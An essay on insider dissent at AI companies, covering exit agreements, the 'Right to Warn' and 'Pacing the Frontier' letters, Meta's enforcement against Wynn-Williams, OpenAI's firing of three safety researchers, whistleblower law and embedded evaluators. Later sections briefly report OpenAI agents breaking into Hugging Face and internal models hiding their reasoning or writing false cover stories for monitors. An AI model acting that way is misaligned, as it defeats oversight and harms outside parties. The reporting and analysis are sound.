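Some former insiders say little in public because they signed contracts that forbid them from saying more. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, Sutskever posted a polite farewell and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Hardly anyone who had left the company would talk about it, so outsiders wondered whether the two were protesting a dangerous secret project. Within days, Piper (2024) attributed the silence to such contracts in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

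### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Piper considered the threat to vested shares unusual.

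The ban on mentioning the agreement misled outsiders about everyone who had signed it. Outsiders could learn nothing from a polite farewell by someone who was not allowed to criticise OpenAI, but because they didn't know about the restriction, the farewell looked like a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing this would cost him a huge sum. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he may have lost less than he feared. His refusal is still good evidence of his sincerity, because he expected the loss when he refused.

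After Piper's article appeared on 17 May, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not cancel vested equity if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI understood this as a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he said he had not known about the provision and should have.

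On 23 May OpenAI announced that it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former employees from existing bans "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Quartz reported, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said this covered a majority of past employees. By August a spokesperson was saying that OpenAI had voided the bans in May for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald (2024). That is broader than the May announcement, and OpenAI didn't explain in either statement what happened to people with mutual agreements. Outsiders therefore still can't be sure that a former executive who says nothing is free to speak.

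That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would also give up the power to exclude critics from private share sales. These sales matter because staff of an unlisted company have few other ways to sell their shares. In its reply, OpenAI only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

The agreements may also have discouraged people from talking to the government. In July 2024, Associated Press (2024) reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking out about the risks of its technology. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley (2024)). According to AIWI, Anthropic also removed such bans from its standard agreements and said it would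 not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

### What confidentiality still covers

Confidentiality agreements still bind even those former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI. A policy OpenAI (2026) published in January lets staff report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, but treats leaks to the media as misconduct. According to the policy, European Union law may protect someone who goes public, but only in limited cases, such as when the danger to the public is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time.

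The policy's general terms promise protection from retaliation to employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI. Only the appendix on the EU includes former employees. Someone who has left an American office still has a duty of confidentiality but is less clearly promised protection from retaliation.

A former employee under such restrictions could probably describe a monitoring failure in detail to a Senate committee but give a newspaper only the conclusion. The public would then hear that things are bad without hearing the specific accusation.

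### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published eighteen days after Piper's article, gave the public a warning of this vaguer kind. In it, the thirteen current and former employees wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

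They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to ban or punish criticism about risk
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The journalist Casey Newton expressed disappointment in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, noting that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. According to Kokotajlo, some employees thought that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had started using an updated GPT-4 before it had been tested properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton accepted that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin, but complained that letters like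 this one contain little about what safe development would look like. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, was harsher and accused the former employees of worrying about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of warning people about the dangers.

People who know something alarming but can't reveal it are about as likely to write a vague letter as people who have only a general fear. Critics therefore can't infer from the vagueness that the signers knew little, nor can supporters infer that contracts kept them from revealing something terrible.

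Newton's complaint about safe development is harder to answer, because no confidentiality agreement prevents a researcher from describing good practice in general terms. Former employees could also say which subjects they can't discuss and whether they have already told a regulator. That would explain to the public why details are missing and give officials a starting point for investigating.

### How Meta enforced an agreement

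OpenAI says it never carried out its threat, but Meta has spent more than a year enforcing a similar non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement that banned her from disparaging the company and accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that criticised Mark Zuckerberg and other executives.

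Meta took Wynn-Williams to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Duffy, in *Ex-Meta executive*, reported for CNN that an emergency arbitrator thought Meta would probably win, and temporarily ordered her to stop promoting the book or making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. Her publisher, Macmillan, pointed out that the order "makes no reference to the claims" in the book (Fortune, 2025). The arbitrator had considered whether she had broken a promise not to criticise Meta, which she could have done even if her statements were true.

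Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026, saying that she had signed under duress. Ortutay (2026) reports in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year to enforce* that, according to the lawsuit, Meta was seeking $50,000 for each breach, and its representatives had attended her public appearances and photographed her to document that she said nothing about the company. The lawsuit also claimed that Meta had objected even when she sat silently on a festival panel, because the other panellists were critics. Meta responded that she was using the courts to sell books, and that her book was "divorced from reality". In August she asked a federal judge to throw out the arbitrator's preliminary decision, while Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she took the money.

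The order gives Meta an advantage in public argument, whether or not the company is right. Meta can call the book false, but Wynn-Williams risks a large penalty if she publicly defends it. Readers who see only the accusation may conclude that she has no answer.

Also in August 2026, Meta asked for sanctions that would have barred another whistleblower from testifying in a trial about social media addiction. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

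### Five kinds of reply

Meta's reply to Wynn-Williams, which Duffy quotes, combined several objections. The company had earlier raised another against Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021 and told the Senate that October that it put profit before safety. Fox Business' *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims* reported the company's answer. Altman's response to Leike's criticism of OpenAI, posted on X, was much friendlier.

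| Kind of reply | What the company said | Who it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | The book contained "out-of-date" claims | Wynn-Williams, 2025 |
| Dismissed for poor performance | Facebook had fired her "for poor performance and toxic behavior" | Wynn-Williams, 2025 |
| Too junior to know | She "never attended a decision-point meeting with C-level executives" | Haugen, 2021 |
| Paid or partisan | She "has been paid by anti-Facebook activists" | Wynn-Williams, 2025 |
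| Partly right | "he's right we have a lot more to do" | Leike, 2024 |

Wynn-Williams left Facebook nearly eight years before her book came out. If her knowledge of its working conditions had the three-year half-life estimated from the whistleblower cases, it would have kept only about 16% of its effect. Meta therefore had a fair objection that her knowledge was too old to support claims about how it behaves now. Meta also said it had set up a team for Myanmar, hired people to review posts and banned hate figures since the violence there that the book discusses. It did not immediately answer when CNN asked how big the team was.

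The objection doesn't undermine the book's account of past events, such as the three-year plan to get Facebook into China that Wynn-Williams says Zuckerberg set out in 2014. Meta replied that the story was old news and that it doesn't operate in China, which makes the story less interesting but gives no reason to think it false. Some of her knowledge may even have become more useful. She described how Joel Kaplan gained influence over the company's decisions on political speech, and Meta made him its top policy executive shortly before the book appeared.

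A company that calls a critic out of date should be able to say what has changed and when. If a former researcher said that an AI company couldn't reliably monitor its models, the company could publish when it introduced a better system, what share of internal use the system covers, and how often it misses bad behaviour that testers have planted. An embedded evaluator could then confirm the figures. Sometimes a single document would do. A copy of OpenAI's new exit form, for example, could have refuted a former employee who claimed in 2025 that the standard paperwork still banned criticism.

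Dismissal for poor performance doesn't make a former employee's account false, since a bad employee can still remember a meeting accurately. Dismissal matters mainly because it gives someone a motive for revenge, or because the reason for it was dishonesty. Meta alleged something close to dishonesty in Wynn-Williams's case. It said that a 2017 investigation, which took more than a month and included interviews with 17 witnesses, had found her allegations of harassment misleading and unfounded. She implies in her book that the company fired her for making the allegations.

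Outsiders can't tell whether Meta fired her over performance or for reporting harassment, because Meta investigated its own executive and they can't check its conclusions against the evidence. Meta's explanation would be much stronger if managers had recorded complaints about her work before she reported harassment. Without such records, it is weak evidence, since an employer can give the same explanation whether a dismissal was fair or retaliatory. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who accused Facebook of neglecting hate and misinformation in developing countries, said the company told her that she, too, was fired over performance.

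Facebook also questioned how much Haugen could know, noting that she had worked there for less than two years and managed nobody. During her Senate testimony, its spokesman Andy Stone tweeted that she had "no direct knowledge" of child safety from her job, and Senator Marsha Blackburn read the tweet aloud, according to Slashdot's *Former Facebook Staffers React to Company's Unapologetic Response to Whistleblower*. Haugen had herself testified that she didn't work on the subject. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) describes her jobs as leading work on civic misinformation and later working on counter-espionage.

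Rank and length of service matter when a claim depends on what the witness saw. Haugen said that Facebook consistently put profit ahead of safety when the two conflicted, but she had never sat in meetings with the top executives, which made her a weaker witness to their reasons. Her job title did not affect what the company's own researchers had found about teenagers.

One way to test this reply is to ask someone senior. Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded Facebook's Civic Integrity team and had left the month before, volunteered his view. Vice quoted him as saying that he had been there for over six years, managed many people and led many decision meetings with top executives. He then defended Haugen's views on regulating algorithms and opening up research as legitimate. This answered the complaint about her rank, though it supported her policy opinions more than any particular fact.

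The statement CNN quoted did not identify the activists who had supposedly paid Wynn-Williams or give the amount. Both details matter, as does the date of any payment, because money received before an accusation may have shaped it, while money received afterwards may just cover living costs for someone who has lost a career. Barnes and colleagues found that an alleged conflict of interest can do real damage, so a company that makes the accusation should give these details. Suspicion can also start without the company's involvement. PolitiFact, for example, found no evidence for a rumour that Haugen was a "plant".

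OpenAI's leaders treated Leike's criticism as partly right. Altman thanked him, said he was sad to see him go, and promised to do the further work that was needed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer post that he and Altman had both signed. It defended the company's approach and said that nobody had a proven playbook for building human-level AI.

Altman's first response was kinder to Leike than anything Meta said about Wynn-Williams, but it conceded little. Leike had said safety had lost out to products, and Altman agreed only that there was more to do, which is true of any company. His reply a day later about the exit agreements was more useful, because he admitted a specific fault and OpenAI changed the paperwork within a week. A company deserves credit for a partial admission if it specifies which part of the criticism is right, what it will change and by when.

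### When the company has a case

Some former employees' accounts are wrong. Meta pointed CNN to posts disputing the events in *Careless People*, written by current and former staff who appear in the book. The current staff had a reason to side with their employer, but the former staff had less of one. Testimony from people who were present is also better evidence than an attack on the author's motives. Meta also complained that the publisher had made "no attempt to verify any" of the book's contents with the company. Checking would have exposed some errors if there were any, though the failure to check doesn't make the book inaccurate.

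Accusations can also fail in court. In October 2026 Meta asked a judge to permanently dismiss a lawsuit by WhatsApp's former head of cybersecurity, who says the company retaliated against him. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that the fourth version of his complaint repeated theories the court had already rejected and still didn't show that the managers responsible knew he had raised concerns. A win for Meta would count against his retaliation claim but wouldn't show whether his security warnings were correct.

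Others join competitors. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the June 2024 letter as former OpenAI employees, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Todor Markov also works there. He was one of the twelve who filed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could fairly ask listeners to take this into account. But safety researchers have few places to work outside the leading companies, so ignoring everyone who joins a rival would exclude many of the people who know most.

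### Why documents changed Haugen's position

Haugen left Facebook with thousands of pages of internal documents and research, according to Fortune (2021). The documents described the company's struggles with human trafficking on its platforms and its failures to protect young users. Her credibility could survive an attack on her rank because anyone who doubted her could read what Facebook's own staff had written. She filed at least eight complaints with the SEC based on the documents, according to PolitiFact.

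Facebook also had to argue about what the documents said. Zuckerberg still said that some of the claims made at the hearing "don't make any sense", according to AIWI, but CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"* shows the company answering specific claims at length. For example, Facebook was accused of relaxing safety measures too soon before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It replied that more than 40 teams had worked on the 2020 election, and that it had considered specific signals from its platforms when phasing the measures out. Readers can compare that answer with the documents without having to judge Haugen herself.

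Facebook's best objection was that Haugen had released a "curated selection". Someone who chooses from thousands of pages can leave out the reassuring ones, even unintentionally. But the company has the remaining pages and could publish any that correct a misleading impression. Documents can also be wrong or outdated, since an internal researcher may have run a poor study or described a proposal that managers later dropped.

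A memo from early 2021 is also not direct evidence about Meta in 2026, but listeners can at least tell from its date how old it is.

Taking documents is risky. OpenAI's policy classes moving its documents outside its computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law". According to Platformer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Whether the law protects a particular disclosure may not be clear until a court decides, so a researcher should see a lawyer before copying files. Giving records to a regulator is generally safer than giving them to a reporter. It may be enough to tell an investigator a document's title and author, because an investigator with the power to demand records can then get it from the company.

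### Whether AI companies call their critics disgruntled

There seems to be no well-documented case of a leading AI company publicly calling a departing safety researcher disgruntled or out of date. OpenAI thanked Leike, wished Miles Brundage well, and answered the June 2024 letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial". Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon. The attacks on Coxon's short time at the company came from other people.

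OpenAI has been less gentle in other disputes. *OpenAI 'categorically disagrees' with Elon Musk's lawsuit against it* (Metz, 2024) reports that when Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI suggested in a memo to staff that he had regrets. OpenAI was guessing at his motive, but Musk was a co-founder who now ran a rival. In October 2026 OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of a breach of trust, which they dispute, but it was explaining the dismissals rather than answering people who had resigned.

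The practice is much better documented at Meta, though the word "disgruntled" is hard to find even there. WLS-AM reported that Meta had called Wynn-Williams a disgruntled former employee, but the station seems to have added the word itself. In the statement it quoted, Meta said only that it had fired her for poor performance.

AI companies may criticize former employees privately to reporters or officials, which would leave no public record. They also have reasons to be polite, since they recruit from the small community their critics belong to. Their leaders have often expressed the same fears, so attacking a researcher for worrying about extinction would look odd. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had less need to answer its former employees, because its exit agreements kept most of them quiet.

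## Dissent by people who keep their jobs

A company can't easily call a current employee out of date, and it has less reason to call one bitter. But managers may adopt the employee's criticism as their own, so that it no longer reveals any disagreement, or the employee may still lose the job. Both happened in the second half of 2026.

### A letter that the bosses signed too

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

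The signers warned that AI research might soon become automated and move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying they didn't want a pause.

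More than three quarters of the signers gave their names. Two years earlier, Neel Nanda had been the only current employee of any company to sign the "Right to Warn" letter by name. Staff may have become braver, but this letter was also much safer to sign. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

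A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer disagrees with the employer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of employees who think their company is reckless signed, and 8% of the others did. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. An observer who had thought one employee in ten disagreed with the company should raise that estimate to about one in seven for a signer.

The letter is better evidence that people inside the companies are frightened, which Mowshowitz considered unmistakable whatever one thinks of the request. Even so, most staff didn't sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, divided the early signatures by LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The others may have disagreed, or may not have heard about the letter yet.

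Seventy people added comments, from which an outsider can learn more than from the signatures. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but had seen it pressure companies to cut corners on safety. By contrast, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead, and Dawn Song of Meta thought deliberate pacing might never be necessary. The Decoder also noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signers disagree with each other.

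The letter's vague wording made this breadth possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, criticized the letter clause by clause for "softpedaling". He thought a phrase like "emerging risks" let the public imagine hacking incidents while signers privately meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many important signatures. Both may be right. If so, a letter nearly everyone can agree on has to leave out most of what an individual employee could add.

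### How governments responded

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws backed coordinated pacing in a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They addressed the letter to the companies, though, and called on them to work together until safety research caught up.

The employees had asked the federal government for help, and Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown that several chief executives had publicly called for, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). David Sacks, his former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask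 for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Sacks rejects the letter's main premise, that no company can risk slowing down alone. His reply also resembles Newport's complaint that Anthropic's staff keep building what they fear.

### Speak out, persuade quietly or quit

In 2025, safety researchers inside and outside the AI companies argued at length about whether employees who privately thought the AI race was madness should say so in public. Those in favour wanted these employees to state openly that an international ban on the most dangerous AI would be better than the race, but didn't demand that they resign. Holding this view while working in the race is not hypocritical, just as it was not hypocritical for the United States to keep its nuclear weapons while negotiating to reduce everyone's.

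Their best argument was that experts who support stopping mislead politicians when they keep quiet to preserve their influence. An official who hears a company's researchers talk about risk may conclude that they want more money for safety, or that they want their company put in charge. Some elected officials reportedly ask whether the experts actually support stopping. Keeping quiet also makes coordination harder, because each company's staff think they are alone.

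Speaking out also makes an employee's stated motive more credible. People who join an AI company to make it safer look the same to outsiders as people who join for the salary and interesting work, and a public statement that annoys the employer helps outsiders distinguish them. When companies cite their safety research as a reason to let them continue, researchers who stay silent seem to approve of the whole enterprise.

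Defenders of quiet influence replied that a public statement would probably either go unnoticed or do harm. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them on technical decisions, where they can make a difference. A blunt memo or a comment in a company-wide chat channel might shift opinion inside the company at less risk. Geoffrey Hinton and other famous scientists had already warned the world, so a few more names would add little. Some researchers also don't support a ban, or think it's too early to ask for one, so their silence could be honest disagreement.

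The same people admitted that at large companies, permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts depends partly on being trusted not to cause an embarrassing headline, and that the communications department often wants to edit the recording. An employee who repeatedly defies the department might be fired. They thought audiences should assume that anyone speaking for a large company is holding something back. If so, an approved interview provides very little evidence about whether the company is safe, and less than an unapproved post does.

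Opponents found this alarming. They argued that a researcher who can keep the job only by never saying that the situation is crazy should quit and give that as the reason. The resignation would make news and make it easier for others to speak, and the researcher could probably do similar work elsewhere. If all the safety researchers left together, politicians would surely ask why. The other side replied that politicians might not notice much difference, because many other employees work on getting models to follow instructions, and a company could easily present their work as safety research.

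A former OpenAI employee who argued for speaking out recalled a vague fear of saying the wrong thing there, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed. He suggested that employees look for statements so reasonable that firing someone for them would be clearly unjust, because then the public would learn something even from the punishment. This is also a way out of the effectiveness trap, since it lets employees use their influence instead of only preserving it.

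However, a norm of speaking out could make researchers' statements less informative to outsiders. If friends and colleagues shun researchers who don't call for a ban, some will call for one without believing in it. Outsiders learn the most from statements that neither the researcher's employer nor friends demanded.

Events in 2026 supported each side a little. In the 2025 debate, one sceptic had doubted that even 50 employees of a company would publicly ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down. More than a thousand signed the July letter, but it asked for much less. Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with Coxon in September without disastrous consequences, and Mills was still describing Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. Anthropic may be unusual, though. One of its employees said in the 2025 debate that such opinions carried little social penalty there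 and might carry more elsewhere.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the paper that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and so damaged the trust that its work required. The first version of the article did not name the researchers, but the Journal later used anonymous sources to identify them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

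The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which the Associated Press covered on 9 October (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

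OpenAI replied on X that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something he wasn't allowed to. A company can also enforce a real rule against people it already wanted to dismiss. The researchers have given more detail than OpenAI, which counts slightly in their favour, but an employer may have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to see the messages to METR and the policy in force at the time, and to know whether OpenAI had let other staff share similar things. METR could presumably settle part of it if both sides agreed.

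Whoever is right, the three lost their access as completely as if they had resigned, and on worse terms. Unlike people who resign, they could not choose the date, prepare a statement, or earn some credibility by giving up money. For eight days the public had mainly OpenAI's version, and in the experiments on persuasion, doubts raised before a message did not fade. Being accused of mishandling secrets is also more damaging to a researcher than being called out of date, because it puts their honesty in question.

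Unlike many dismissed employees, all three had already put their names to a relevant statement, the July letter. Wang had written beside her name that she worried about a race "going much faster than is ideal for safety" unless companies' incentives changed. So at least her concern about the race predates her dismissal. Her comment doesn't show that she was in conflict with OpenAI, because OpenAI had endorsed the same letter.

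The researchers feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had weakened its culture of open disagreement. That is plausible even if the dismissals were fair. Employees who don't know which disclosure was judged unacceptable will tend to avoid anything that might resemble it, and they may know that most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. Observers should therefore infer even less from the silence of OpenAI's staff than before October, and somewhat more from any criticism they sign.

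### What unnamed employees can add

Seven weeks later, the employees who talked to Mills described things that a former employee could have known first-hand only if they had left very recently. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

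This inside knowledge is about as current as it can be, but readers can do little to test it. Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of them outside Anthropic and OpenAI, which together have about 16,000 employees by Trask's count. The sources said that "many" of those employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, which could mean fifty people or five thousand. Readers also cannot tell whether the person who described the cover stories had seen one or only heard about it.

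Anonymity matters less for some of the claims. One researcher argued that models smarter than people could trick them, and anyone can assess that argument without knowing who made it. The claim about stronger unreleased models has outside support, since one of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Neither company denied having such models in the replies Mills quoted, and Anthropic volunteered that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The claim that executives are out of touch has no such support, so its credibility depends almost entirely on who made it and how often they meet the executives.

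A reporter could fill part of this gap without exposing anyone by giving at least a rough count of the sources at each company and of those who work on safety, and by saying which of them saw the behaviour themselves.

### What whistleblower law protects

Employees might speak under their own names more often if the law protected them. In December 2026, legal protection depended on where they worked, what they did there and whom they told.

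| | Does it cover former employees? | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? | Does it protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not explicitly | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Not explicitly |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Yes | Only partly | In limited cases |
| The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |

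SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak might well have qualified if he worked under Californian law, but Coxon, who did pretraining research, probably wouldn't have. The law protects reports about conduct that breaks no other rule, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee fired for a protected report can sue, but the law doesn't clearly protect someone who first reports the danger after leaving.

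SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients it covers, so a researcher who tells METR about a danger can't count on being protected, even if the company invited METR in.

European law gives more protection to people who have left. The whistleblower directive protects those who learned of a breach in a job that has since ended, as well as contractors, and no employment contract can waive its protections. It mainly covers breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. These laws are unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco much.

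The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, is still only a proposal. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers that a company has broken federal law, or has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. This would address much of the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter that ordinary whistleblower law does not cover risks nobody has regulated yet.

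Anthropic's stock market listing has given its staff one new protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the collapse of Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. If a company told investors that it could monitor its models, the Act might protect an employee who reported that it couldn't.

None of these laws can make an audience believe anyone. At best they make speaking less risky, which also makes a warning slightly weaker proof of the speaker's sincerity. That trade is surely worthwhile, because more people would come forward and investigators could compare their accounts.

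### Evaluators with employee-like access

An embedded evaluator can get current knowledge out of a company without an employee having to risk their career. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In OpenAI's November pilot, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

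| | Access | Freedom to publish | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who resigned | None, apart from friends and memory | Can criticise, but can't reveal trade secrets | No longer needs the company's approval, but may have a grudge or work for a rival |
| A named current employee | Current models, colleagues and documents, within limits | Whatever the employer tolerates or the law protects | Depends on the company for pay, and often for shares |
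| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | Works for an outside body, but needs Anthropic's consent to be there |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope includes | No veto, but OpenAI can redact and request delays | Work for outside bodies, but need OpenAI's consent to be there |

In theory, the evaluators do better than either kind of insider, and they have no shares whose value depends on their findings. METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research also showed that evaluators can reach conclusions the company might not have published on its own.

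The redactions limit the assessment more than the word "narrow" implies. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from it, so readers have to take its conclusions on trust, much as they do with an unnamed employee's claims. Unlike an unnamed employee, though, METR has a public record and a reputation to lose.

Outside evaluators of AI companies are also in a weaker position than bank examiners. Examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't end an inspection because it dislikes the findings. An AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement or set its scope to exclude an awkward subject, as OpenAI did when it confined the Hugging Face investigation to roughly one week. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful that a researcher who has already resigned doesn't have.

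Evaluators also need employees, because six people can't read everything in a company of several thousand. They rely on staff to tell them where to look and which official accounts to doubt. Evaluators are well placed to hear this, since they can check what an employee says against internal records and report it without naming the employee. But the dispute over Korbak was about this kind of conversation. Although OpenAI still works with METR and has since given it more access, an employee who remembers what happened in October may answer METR's questions correctly without volunteering anything more.
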